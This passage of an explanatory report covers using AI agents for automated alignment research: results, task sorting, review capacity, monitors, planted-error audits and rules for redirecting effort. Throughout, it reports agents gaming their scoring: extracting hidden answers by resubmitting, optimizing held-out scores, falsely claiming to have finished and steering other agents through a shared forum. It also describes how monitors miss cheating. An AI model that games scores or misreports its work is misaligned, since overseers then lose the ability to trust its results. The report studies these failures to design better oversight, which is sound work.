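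The result only partly carried over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

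The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others obtained hidden answers from the scoring server. An agent could change its prediction for one test example, resubmit, and learn the correct answer from whether the score rose or fell. With unlimited submissions, it could do this for every example. Capping submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The August system prevented this kind of cheating by having agents submit a trained model, which the evaluator runs on examples the agents never see.

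Wen and colleagues also tested how much to tell the agents. Giving each AAR a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, worked much better than giving them all the same start. Agents with the same start crowded into a few approaches, though they still nearly tripled the human score. Fixed workflows made the agents perform worse, because an agent that had to plan, write code, run a small test and then train in full could not pause for a quick check of a doubtful assumption. A long list of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance also did much worse than vague directions, because many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice. A team preparing projects before crunch time should therefore probably describe questions and leave the methods open.

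The findings on workflows and idea lists come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale. The August system is stricter than their advice suggests, since it requires a mini-paper and approval before every training run. Nobody has published a test of this requirement's drawbacks. The two experiments' results seem to conflict on starting directions, which helped in the first and did nothing in the second. A plausible reason is that the August agents worked on well-studied failures and had read a survey of the best methods, so they already knew which approaches to try. On a less explored problem, a team risks little by starting its agents in different directions.

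Sharing results also seems to help. Wen and colleagues found that agents did best when the system copied all findings into each agent's workspace, because searching a remote database turned up only what they already knew to look for. In the August study, a run without the forum closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 23% in the ordinary setup, but each version ran only once, and repeated runs differ by more than those 6 points.

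A forum can also spread bad judgement. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which reuses the weak-to-strong environment, describes agents that cannot message each other but can still steer a colleague by choosing which results to post and presenting their own direction as more promising. Another study by Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. An alignment team might therefore let some agents work without reading the forum and compare their conclusions with the others'.

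### A rule for sorting tasks

The August system worked because agents could make many attempts and a program could score each one. This suggests sorting tasks by how long they are compared with the agent's time horizon and by how easily someone can check the result. Task length affects how often the agent succeeds, and ease of checking affects how much harm a failure does.

Suppose a person would need *H* hours to do a task, *b* hours to describe it to an agent and *c* hours to check each attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the check always catches failures, the person will spend an average of *b* + *c*/*p* hours to get a good result. Assigning the task saves time if that is less than *H*. At the 46% success rate that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours, assigning a three-hour task that takes 15 minutes to describe saves time only if each check takes less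 than about an hour and a quarter. When a program does the checking, *c* is close to zero, and even a task at which the agent succeeds one time in 100 can be worth assigning.

This changes if the check is unreliable. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good result but also 30% of bad ones. About 3% of accepted results will be wrong on tasks where the agent succeeds 90% of the time, 23% on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and 73% on tasks where it succeeds only 10% of the time. More attempts do not help, because they mostly give the agent more chances to get a bad result accepted.

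| | Well within the time horizon | Near or beyond the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Assign it and check automatically | Assign many attempts, or divide it at points where a program can check progress |
| **Hard to check** | Assign a draft, and have a person examine the reasoning | A person keeps it and assigns only the parts that others can check |

The long, easy-to-check tasks in the top right suit the overnight queues in METR's game. The rule has a weakness because an agent's horizon on messy work is probably shorter than METR's self-contained tasks suggest, and nobody knows by how much. A team should record how often its own agents succeed at each kind of work and use those figures once it has enough.

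### Four sample tasks

Tuning a monitor is close to what the AARs already do. The team has transcripts with known sabotage, so a program can count how much of it the monitor catches. Chen and colleagues suggest using AARs for similar work on protocols for controlling untrusted AI. The team should fix the rate of false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would otherwise score well, just as refusing everything does in safety training. It should also use several kinds of sabotage, because gains on one test may not carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but did 12% worse than no training on one related benchmark and gained only 2% on another.

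An agent can write an evaluation's test cases and scoring code, but it is harder to check whether they measure the right thing. In the August study, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark. They checked that the answers were correct, that the test differed from others for the same failure, that it provoked the intended behavior and that it ran quickly enough. Checking 50 items for each of the study's 40 to 60 benchmarks would take perhaps 30 to 50 hours at a minute per item, which is a reasonable amount of time for tests that thousands of attempts will rely on. A team could have a person specify the behavior in detail before assigning the writing to an agent. Detailed specification also helped most in the benchmark experiments by Li and colleagues.

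**Interpreting an ambiguous result.** An agent may need only minutes to write an explanation, but the task belongs in the bottom row of the table because a wrong explanation can sound as convincing as a right one. Chen and colleagues left one such result unresolved. They used Petri, where lower scores are safer, to audit four methods for reducing deception. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Perhaps the benchmarks could not distinguish the better methods, the small models could not become much safer, or the gains continued too slowly for the test to detect.

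A team could ask an agent to list such explanations, say what each one predicts and run the experiments that would distinguish them. The agent might add new benchmarks or train a larger model for longer. The team could check this work, and a person would still decide which explanation the results support. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents made that decision badly on their own.

**Choosing a research direction.** The team will never see how the rejected directions would have turned out, so no program can score the choice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people played in the weak-to-strong experiment. The August results don't show that people can stop proposing directions, because the human ideas in that study were only methods for reaching a target that people had already set.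 Agents can still inform the choice. Wen and colleagues suggest having them run pilot experiments to find out how well a direction would do with a given amount of computing power. A person can then compare directions using evidence that was once impractical to collect.

### What a task description contains

Agents need a description that sets the goal and the limits without prescribing every step. The August briefing defined the failure, explained the scoring, listed each benchmark with the model's current score, mentioned a hidden test, and set out the hard rules. Other parts of the system enforced the time limits and the required documentation. A team can combine these in a single description:

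| Part | Reducing hallucination (August study) | Tuning a monitor (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Assert only what the source supports, while staying useful | Catch more sabotage, with false alarms on at most 1% of honest runs |
| Budget | One GPU for about 30 minutes per method | The same, plus $1,000 of model usage in total |
| Permitted resources | Public data and the target model's own text, but no benchmark data or text from larger models | Training transcripts, but no access to the test transcripts or the monitor in use |
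| Stopping rule | 48 hours, or when scores stop improving | 48 hours, or 40 methods in a row without improvement |
| Required evidence | Mini-paper before training, code, and scores from a separate evaluator | The same, plus three repeat runs and results on a kind of sabotage the agents never saw |

The goal should list the shortcuts that do not count as solutions. The hallucination briefing included a warning that refusing, hedging and always rejecting a claim would not raise the score. Such a list is easier to write for a known failure than for a new one, because people have already seen the obvious tricks.

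Limits on resources can make a task much harder. When Chen and colleagues restricted AARs working on sycophancy to ordinary supervised training, with any data they liked, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% without the restriction. A rule against using a larger model's answers may still be worthwhile, since it shows whether the method works without a stronger teacher. The system should also enforce the most important rules. In the August study, the AARs ran under a user account that could not open the held-out data, so protecting that data did not depend on their good behavior.

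A stopping rule saves computing power but can end a search too soon. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the best submission came 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. The twelve agents shared 96 GPUs, so those 80 hours used 7,680 GPU-hours. Stopping after 40 submissions without improvement would have saved roughly 50 of the 80 hours. But the run on the smaller model improved from 18.3 on the third day to 21.6 on the last, and a strict limit might have ended it before then. Teams can reduce this risk by stopping most agents and letting one or two continue.

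Teams should require agents to report failures as well as successes, so that the next agent or person can avoid repeating the failures. Wen and colleagues point out that AARs record every dead end by default, whereas human researchers usually publish only what worked. Teams should also ask for repeat runs of the best method, to rule out luck. People can read only so many results, which limits how much evidence is useful.

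### Why open-ended research is different

Other agents have also worked this way successfully in capabilities research. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of four agents trained a 4-billion-parameter model in 104 hours for about $12,000, raising its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the developer's own release. The task again had an automatic score, and the agents mainly combined known methods. Success in Anthropic's study is therefore evidence that agents can optimize a good measure, which many people already expected. Alignment research is often difficult because nobody has such a measure.

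The failures in the study are also simpler than their names suggest. The power-seeking tests include choices in text adventure games. "Deception" means a small model under pressure says something it knows to be false, which is very different from a capable model hiding its aims from its developers over weeks. A team could close the whole gap on the benchmark and learn little about whether its next agent is scheming. Chen and colleagues say the results may not generalize to research that is hard to supervise. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later replaced "reliably" with a reference to "well-characterized" failures.

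New or very rare failures may have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a test. Both would help, but someone would still have to notice that an unfamiliar behavior is a problem. Known failures may also be slow to study in stronger systems. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days, testing 150 fixes on five machines, with each machine running one test at a time, would take 90 days instead of two.

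Carlsmith and others hope that agents can help make fuzzy tasks crisper. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a method that let weak supervisors train stronger models well might also train AARs to judge work that people struggle to check. The attempt on Sonnet 4 produced no measurable gain, although the researchers tried only one idea with a simple scoring method and suspected that they had not drawn out what the model knew. Until such a method works on a fuzzy task with known answers, agents' benchmark scores would give a team little reason to assign them that task.

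## How agents' work is reviewed

A team must either check or trust each experiment, analysis and change to shared code that its agents produce. If the agents finish 200 of these outputs a day and a person needs two hours to check one, checking them all takes 400 hours a day. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking can cover 30 outputs, or 15%. The team would need 67 reviewers to check everything.

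### What reviewers catch, with and without screening

In Anthropic's August study, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts. At that rate, about five of the team's 200 daily outputs would involve cheating. Reviewers who picked outputs at random and never missed cheating would find an average of 0.7 cases a day, and none on almost half of days.

Automated screening can help reviewers catch much more cheating. Suppose an AI monitor reads all 200 outputs and flags 80% of the cheating and 5% of the honest work. It would flag about 14 outputs, four of which involve cheating. Reviewers could investigate all 14 in 27 hours and still have time to check 16 outputs chosen at random. They would find about four of the five cases of cheating, instead of fewer than one without the monitor.

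The gain depends on how many false alarms the monitor raises. If it flags 20% of honest work, reviewers face about 43 alarms a day and have time for only 30. They find 2.7 cases on average and have no time left for a random sample.

It also depends on the 80%, which a team cannot work out from the alarms alone. The 2.4% is a minimum. If the August study's monitor missed half of the cheating, the real rate was nearly 5%, and a similar monitor would probably keep missing the same kinds of cases. The team would find out only if people also read outputs that the monitor had passed. Honest mistakes are probably more common than cheating, and a monitor built to spot cheating may miss them.

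A team can save time by checking only the outputs it relies on. Most of the 1,601 methods in the August study needed no human review because nobody planned to use them. But selecting the best results can favor dishonest ones. If 2.4% of outputs involve cheating and cheating makes an output five times as likely to be chosen, about 11% of the chosen outputs will involve it. This did not happen in the August study, but a team with weaker safeguards can't count on the same result.

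### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have already run short of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before adding them to the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the cautious estimate of AI's own contribution was lower, at about 1.5 times.

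The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, commenting on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, while still approving about half without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

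The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warned that such measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

This was one company, with no limits on its AI spending, but open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help were closed without explicit review. Projects also approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were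 producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. The comment rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to take longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to approval, even after allowing for their size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the extra work may take different forms in different places.

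Research review has the same basic problem as code review, since agents produce work quickly while reviewers' hours stay fixed, and a tired reviewer can approve a paper or a code change without comment. The main difference is that a mistaken approval is harder to notice in research. Faulty code may crash or annoy a customer, and a developer can then undo the change, so a flat rate of reversals is somewhat reassuring. If a team wrongly concludes that a model is not scheming, nothing crashes, so a safety team that has retracted no findings has learned very little about whether they are right. Pull requests were also small, with a median of 61 lines in April 2026, and a reviewer could often judge one by what the code did. A research reviewer also has to judge whether the experiment answers the question.

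### How errors pass review when nobody intends harm

More reviewers would help less if they often approved bad work after reading it. Bowkis and colleagues expect this in automated alignment research even if no agent is scheming, mainly because of how developers train agents. Training that rewards human approval teaches agents to avoid mistakes that people notice, but does much less to teach them to avoid mistakes that people miss.

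For example, a batch of research might contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find ten errors and miss ten. After further training, the agents avoid nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find about two errors and miss about eight. The agents appear to make less than a fifth as many mistakes as before, but the number that reviewers miss has fallen by only 18%.

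Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could examine the whole experimental design without thinking about the file name. Models can pick up much subtler clues, including signs of who wrote a text.

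As agents produce more work, they also make more errors, and hurried reviewers catch fewer of them. Later, the argument that a far more capable system is safe might depend on concepts that people cannot understand, and then they could not check it however much time they had.

Other sciences recover from bad judgement because later work corrects it. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop the idea. A company that wrongly trusted its next model might not get the chance to correct its mistake.

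Bowkis and colleagues argue for these effects but did not measure their size. The errors they cite from current models are mostly easy to catch. In developers' own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. They worry about the errors that remain after training has removed such obvious failures.

Carlsmith gives a reason to be more hopeful about reviewing the work of agents that are about as good as top human experts. Anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI already assumes that people can recognize good alignment research, so direct human review should be nearly enough for research at that level. But he adds that experts already disagree about which human alignment research is good, and his argument assumes that reviewers have time to read the work.

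### When many studies share one flaw

Checking every paper perfectly would still not be enough if they all relied on one theory, as the ten papers on scheming discussed earlier did. If ten independent studies each have a 10% chance of misleading the team, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they all depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead the team rises to at least 5%, and checking the studies one by one would not reveal the problem.

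More studies that rely on the same assumption would not help. Adding one that avoids the assumption, and also misleads 10% of the time, would cut the chance that every study misleads the team to about 0.5%. A team should therefore use some of its agents to look for a different kind of evidence. It should also have a reviewer read related studies together and ask what would have to be false for all of them to fail at once.

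That question can be hard to answer because a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. An agent could simplify the problem by picking out a few key papers, but the team would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an agent periodically design a few new studies to capture what a large body of work has found. The team would score these studies by whether another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original work. Reviewers would have much less to read, though a flaw shared by the original studies could carry over into the new ones.

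### Two proposed remedies and their weaknesses

Rewarding agents for human approval won't remove errors that people cannot reliably spot. Bowkis and colleagues see two other ways to train agents to do research that is hard to judge.

One approach is to train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, a team could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then be good at designing new ones. The team could not directly check whether this had worked, because it cannot grade the new designs reliably. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict a bad measure. A good theory of how skills carry over would solve this, but nobody has one yet.

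The other remedy is scalable oversight, which could mean breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person only has to settle one crucial point. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how far results from a deliberately flawed model apply to the team's next real one. The answers then have to be combined. Existing methods mostly assume that this is simple, but in a safety assessment many of the answers are uncertain and depend on one another.

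Carlsmith illustrates the limits of this approach with a large group of crowd workers judging a new string theory paper. They would probably fail even if someone divided the paper into small questions and AI systems debated each one in front of them. Experts judging work slightly beyond their own level have a much better chance. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so a team preparing for crunch time now would have to combine simpler checks.

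### Tests and reproducible evidence

Rerunning the work takes the fewest resources of any check. If every output comes with its code, data and settings, a separate machine can repeat the experiment and compare the numbers. The August study allowed half an hour of training per method. At that rate, repeating all 200 of the team's daily outputs would take 100 GPU-hours and almost no human time. Rerunning catches invented results, code that does not run and results that depend on luck. The August system also rejected any write-up that left out a detail another researcher would need to repeat the run, such as a training setting.

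Tests can only check what their writers thought to include. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. A research result can also be repeatable and still answer the wrong question.

Reproducible work may still be hard to read. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the AI safety organization Arcadia Impact described three projects in which it gave fleets of Claude agents a research task. The agents' language always became harder to follow as the work went on. Late in one project, an agent described its result as "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". A reader suggested that the research agent submit only written instructions, which a second agent would carry out to produce the score. The instructions would have to be clear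 enough for the second agent to follow, so they would also show a reviewer the method. However, the second agent would repeat any mistake in the method's design.

### Held-out evaluation

A held-out evaluation scores an agent's work on data the agent has not seen. It catches methods that fit only the practice data, which is a common problem. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents in Anthropic's first experiment tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and datasets they worked with.

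The protection weakens if agents keep getting scores back. In one Arcadia project, four to six agents worked for about 16 hours, and every submission received a score on hidden data. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then copied agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were working on. One agent had decided that the public score was uninformative and was optimizing the hidden one directly. Another had concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise, so it submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

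A team can keep a second hidden test and use it only once, at the end. This gives an unbiased final score but may not stop agents from wasting time. One reader told Claude that a final hidden test was what mattered, but Claude still spent its last 13 submissions on the same algorithm with different random seeds.

Held-out data cannot show whether a team is measuring the right thing. In another Arcadia project, the score reached its maximum almost at once. The agents then invented harder tests, and the team considered this project the most successful of its three. In the third, AI judges graded a blog post that the agents were supposed to improve with new evidence. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the judges' scores were noisy and kept resubmitting it. When people asked for good research instead, the agents kept pursuing the score.

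Questioning agents in the middle of a run was useful, and it also revealed good work in a run that a researcher had given up on. But agents can lie when questioned. One reader pointed out that asking an agent whether it would behave differently without competition may change the answer, and thought the record of what the agents had submitted was better evidence.

### A second agent with different training

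An AI reviewer can read all 200 outputs overnight, including the code and logs that people rarely open. It is good at finding inconsistencies, missing controls and unsupported claims. But it may miss the same things as the agent that did the work, particularly if both are copies of one model. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who said staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output.

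A reviewer from another company, or one trained on different data, should share fewer of these blind spots, and the benefit depends heavily on how many fewer. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% of errors get past both. If the second catches just a third of what the first missed, 20% get through. The August study did not test whether a differently trained monitor would have caught more, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

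A team can roughly estimate how many flawed outputs two reviewers have both missed by comparing what each found. If one finds 12 flawed outputs and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, they have found 14 in total. The usual estimate of the true total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15, so they have probably missed one. This assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, and the estimate will be too low if they tend to miss the same flaws.

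AI reviewers can also rank problems poorly or miss them. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' test listed fatal objections alongside minor ones. On HackBench, the best monitor missed about a quarter of the cheating commands. A team should look more closely when an AI reviewer objects, and give much less weight to its approval.

### Simulated reviewer comments

Cunningham's idea from METR's game is to attach to each report the agents' guesses at what senior colleagues would say about it. This catches familiar objections early but is likely to miss new ones.

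The method can also encourage the kind of error that worries Bowkis and colleagues. An agent that revises a report until it predicts no more objections from a particular reviewer is optimizing for that reviewer's approval. Some of its changes will fix real problems, and others may only hide them from the reviewer. A team could limit this by showing the predicted comments to the researcher in charge rather than to the agent, and by sometimes sending the report to a colleague whose comments the agent has not tried to predict. It could also record the real comments that the agent failed to predict, which show what the reviewer still contributes.

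### Full human audits of a random sample

In an audit, a person spends hours on a single output, reading the code, repeating key steps and questioning the design. Audits catch problems that no monitor or test was designed to detect, and choosing the outputs at random lets the team estimate how common those problems are. Audits miss problems that people cannot recognize even with plenty of time.

If a share *f* of outputs is flawed, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one flawed output is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find one at flaw rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. The first row below applies the same formula to the 2.4% rate.

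| Share of outputs that are flawed | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 29 | 95 | 190 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A team that read 30 random outputs a day would reach 190 in just over six days, so it would soon learn that a problem existed. Showing that problems are rare takes longer. If reviewers found no flaws in 300 random outputs, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs were flawed. Reviewing 300 would take ten working days, in which agents would have produced 2,000 outputs, and up to 20 could still be flawed. If reviewers noticed only half of the flaws in the outputs they read, the limit would be 2%, or 40 outputs.

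Bodkin and colleagues propose random audits to test whether staff understand what their agents have produced. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, read up on it and then question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display material but would have to answer in their own words. Together, they would need to explain the design, the code and the reasons for their decisions. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, beyond what the field already knows. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they passed. A failure would not affect anyone's performance review.

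An audit that questions staff about how the work was done would catch cases that checks on outputs can miss, where the work looks fine but nobody on the team knows how it was done. It would miss mistakes in work that staff understand and agree with. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for checking leading AI developers that makes staff understanding a condition for continuing. The audit could also be expensive for a small team, because the auditors would need expert knowledge and months of access. A team could try a cheaper version by having a colleague from another project ask the questions.

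People also seem to check more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable verified more and relied less on automation. A few audits might therefore improve unaudited work too, although people may become less careful if audits are very rare.

### Planted errors

The team does not know what fraction of errors each of these checks misses. The most direct way to estimate it is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with agents' help, to learn which types of error get through and which review methods work best. They report no results. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar plan by Chan and colleagues, who would direct an AI system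 to sabotage experiments and see whether a company's oversight caught it.

The team with ten reviewers could do a simple version. In a month of 20 working days, its agents produce 4,000 outputs, and reviewers read 600 of them, chosen at random. The team secretly plants 20 errors in those 600, and the reviewers find 12, or 60%. They also find 18 outputs with real flaws. If they catch real flaws at the same rate, about 30 of the 600 outputs were flawed, or 5%, and so were about 170 of the 3,400 unread outputs. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, so the number of flawed unread outputs could be between about 130 and 260, without allowing for chance in the other figures.

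Checking 20 outputs takes only 40 of the reviewers' 1,200 hours that month. The team has to keep a private record of every planted error and remove them all before anyone uses the work. It should not tell reviewers how many errors to expect, and it should test the AI monitors with the same errors.

Planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch the types of error that somebody thought to plant. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, especially if an agent wrote them in a way that other agents recognize. The team can make them more realistic by copying errors that reviewers missed and someone discovered later. Chan and colleagues also suggest checking who reviewed the work containing such errors and how long each error took to surface. These checks are slow because a team learns about a missed error only after it turns up elsewhere.

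The catch rate is most useful when a team measures it regularly. If the rate falls as agents improve or as their output grows, the team can run fewer agents, or move researchers from running agents to reviewing, before it relies on too much bad work.

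## When and how to redirect effort

If reviewers start missing more errors, someone has to move researchers from projects they care about to reviewing, even though others will say the evidence is too thin. A team that waits until crunch time to argue about this could lose weeks. Setting a decision rule before crunch time lets the team have most of the argument while nobody knows whose project will lose people.

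### The parts of a decision rule

A usable rule for redirecting effort has six parts: the observation that triggers it, the recorded evidence of whether that observation is real, the person who decides, the action, the deadline for acting, and the condition for reversing the action.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026 for agents that seem to be breaking out of their limits. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that look for signs such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. When the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI published no condition for restarting a paused activity.

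It also matters whether a person or a program carries out the pause, because nobody may answer the page. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's pause was automatic, but OpenAI's own description leaves it to staff. The alert can take up to 30 minutes to arrive, so an agent might have an hour before anyone stops it. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Blocking first is safer but interrupts more legitimate work.

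The person who decides when to redirect effort needs the authority to do so in advance. In her full interview with Wiblin, published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra said a grant at Open Philanthropy, where she then worked, could need two to four layers of approval. She doubted that this process would suit a sudden billion-dollar decision about AI labor. If each layer took a week, four layers would take a month, and the window might last only twelve months. A playbook can let one person redirect a limited amount of effort immediately and leave larger changes to the company's leaders.

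### Two sample rules

The two rules below are illustrations. The numbers are invented, and a real team would replace them with its own.

| Part | Reviewers miss too much | AI takes over the company's research |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reviewers catch fewer than 10 of 20 planted errors, twice within two weeks | For two months in a row, AI both writes and reviews more than half of the changes to research code |
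| Evidence | A list of the planted errors, held by someone who does no reviewing | Counts from the code system, plus a person's reading of 50 random changes |
| Who decides | Head of the alignment team, or a named deputy | Head of research, or a named deputy |
| Action | Stop a third of the agents and move two researchers to reviewing | Raise safety work's share of agent computing power from 10% to 20% |
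| Deadline | Two working days | Ten working days, after which the increase happens unless the head of research refuses in writing |
| Reversal | Reviewers catch at least 11 of 20 in two tests in a row | The share stays below 40% for two months, or safety teams leave half of the extra power unused |

The first rule requires two bad tests because one is weak evidence. If reviewers catch 60% of errors on average, they will still catch fewer than 10 of 20 in about 13% of tests. A team that tested monthly and acted on a single bad result would have about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second bad result before acting lowers that chance to about 18%, but it also delays the response to a real decline. If the catch rate had fallen to 40%, a single test would come out bad 76% of the time, while two in a row would both come out bad only 57% of the time.

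The second rule triggers at 50% and reverses at 40%, so that small movements around one number do not shift computing power back and forth. The increase also happens by default if the head of research does nothing. Doing nothing is the easiest choice in a hurried period, and without this default, inaction would favor whatever the company was already doing.

### Triggers and how they can mislead

Cotra's preferred indicator is the share of proposed code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. It measures how much authority a company has given its agents as well as how capable they are. She reasoned that needing people to manage, approve and review the work limits how fast research can go.

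This share could mislead. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes without human review also rose, although the company was selling software, not automating AI research. The number also depends on what counts as a review. In April 2026 it was 32%, but it would be 79% if silent approvals didn't count. A company that wanted to avoid setting off the trigger could ask its staff to click "approve" more often. A person would have to read some changes, as in the sample rule, to find out how reliable the approvals were.

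Cotra also wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, because a company could use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. But she expects benchmarks to level off before they justify an alarm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. A trigger based on such a test can fire while agents are still weak at everything else, and after that the test can no longer measure progress.

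She considers observed productivity the best evidence, but by the time a company can see that it is making discoveries faster, it has less time left to prepare. Early signs are easy to dismiss, so a team could respond to them with actions that take little effort and wait for stronger evidence before making larger changes. A rise in AI-reviewed code might be enough reason to finish a backlog of project descriptions, while moving half of the company's agents would require evidence of faster research.

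Waiting to redirect effort until AI has fully automated research would probably be too late. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. But it is harder to tell when a lower threshold has been reached. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its August risk report, did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Two months later, METR estimated that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about double the earlier pace. A team that had planned to redirect effort once research was "twice as fast" would have been left arguing about which estimate to use.

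**The R&D Automation Index.** In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, the share could change when the rating model changes. If a team used the index to decide when to redirect effort, a model that overrated AI work would trigger the change too early, and one that underrated it to avoid attention could trigger it too late. The team could keep the old rating model, have it re-rate a sample of each month's work and ask people to rate the same sample.

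The index can also jump in a single month after a modest improvement, if many projects were just short of the line where Claude "leads" them. Nor does Claude's share of the work measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, though in practice AI helps with the rest as well.

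Two data points are also too few to forecast from. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. If instead its odds keep multiplying at the same rate, they will grow from 0.35 to at least 12 by then, a share of about 92%. A team that planned to act at 75% would have half a year or more to wait under the first projection and almost no time under the second.

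*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants, proposes two thresholds. A company crosses the first when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If agents simply multiply each person's output, a company reaches this threshold when they double it. The highest estimates Anthropic's staff gave of their own uplift would put the company far past this point, though METR gave those estimates little weight.

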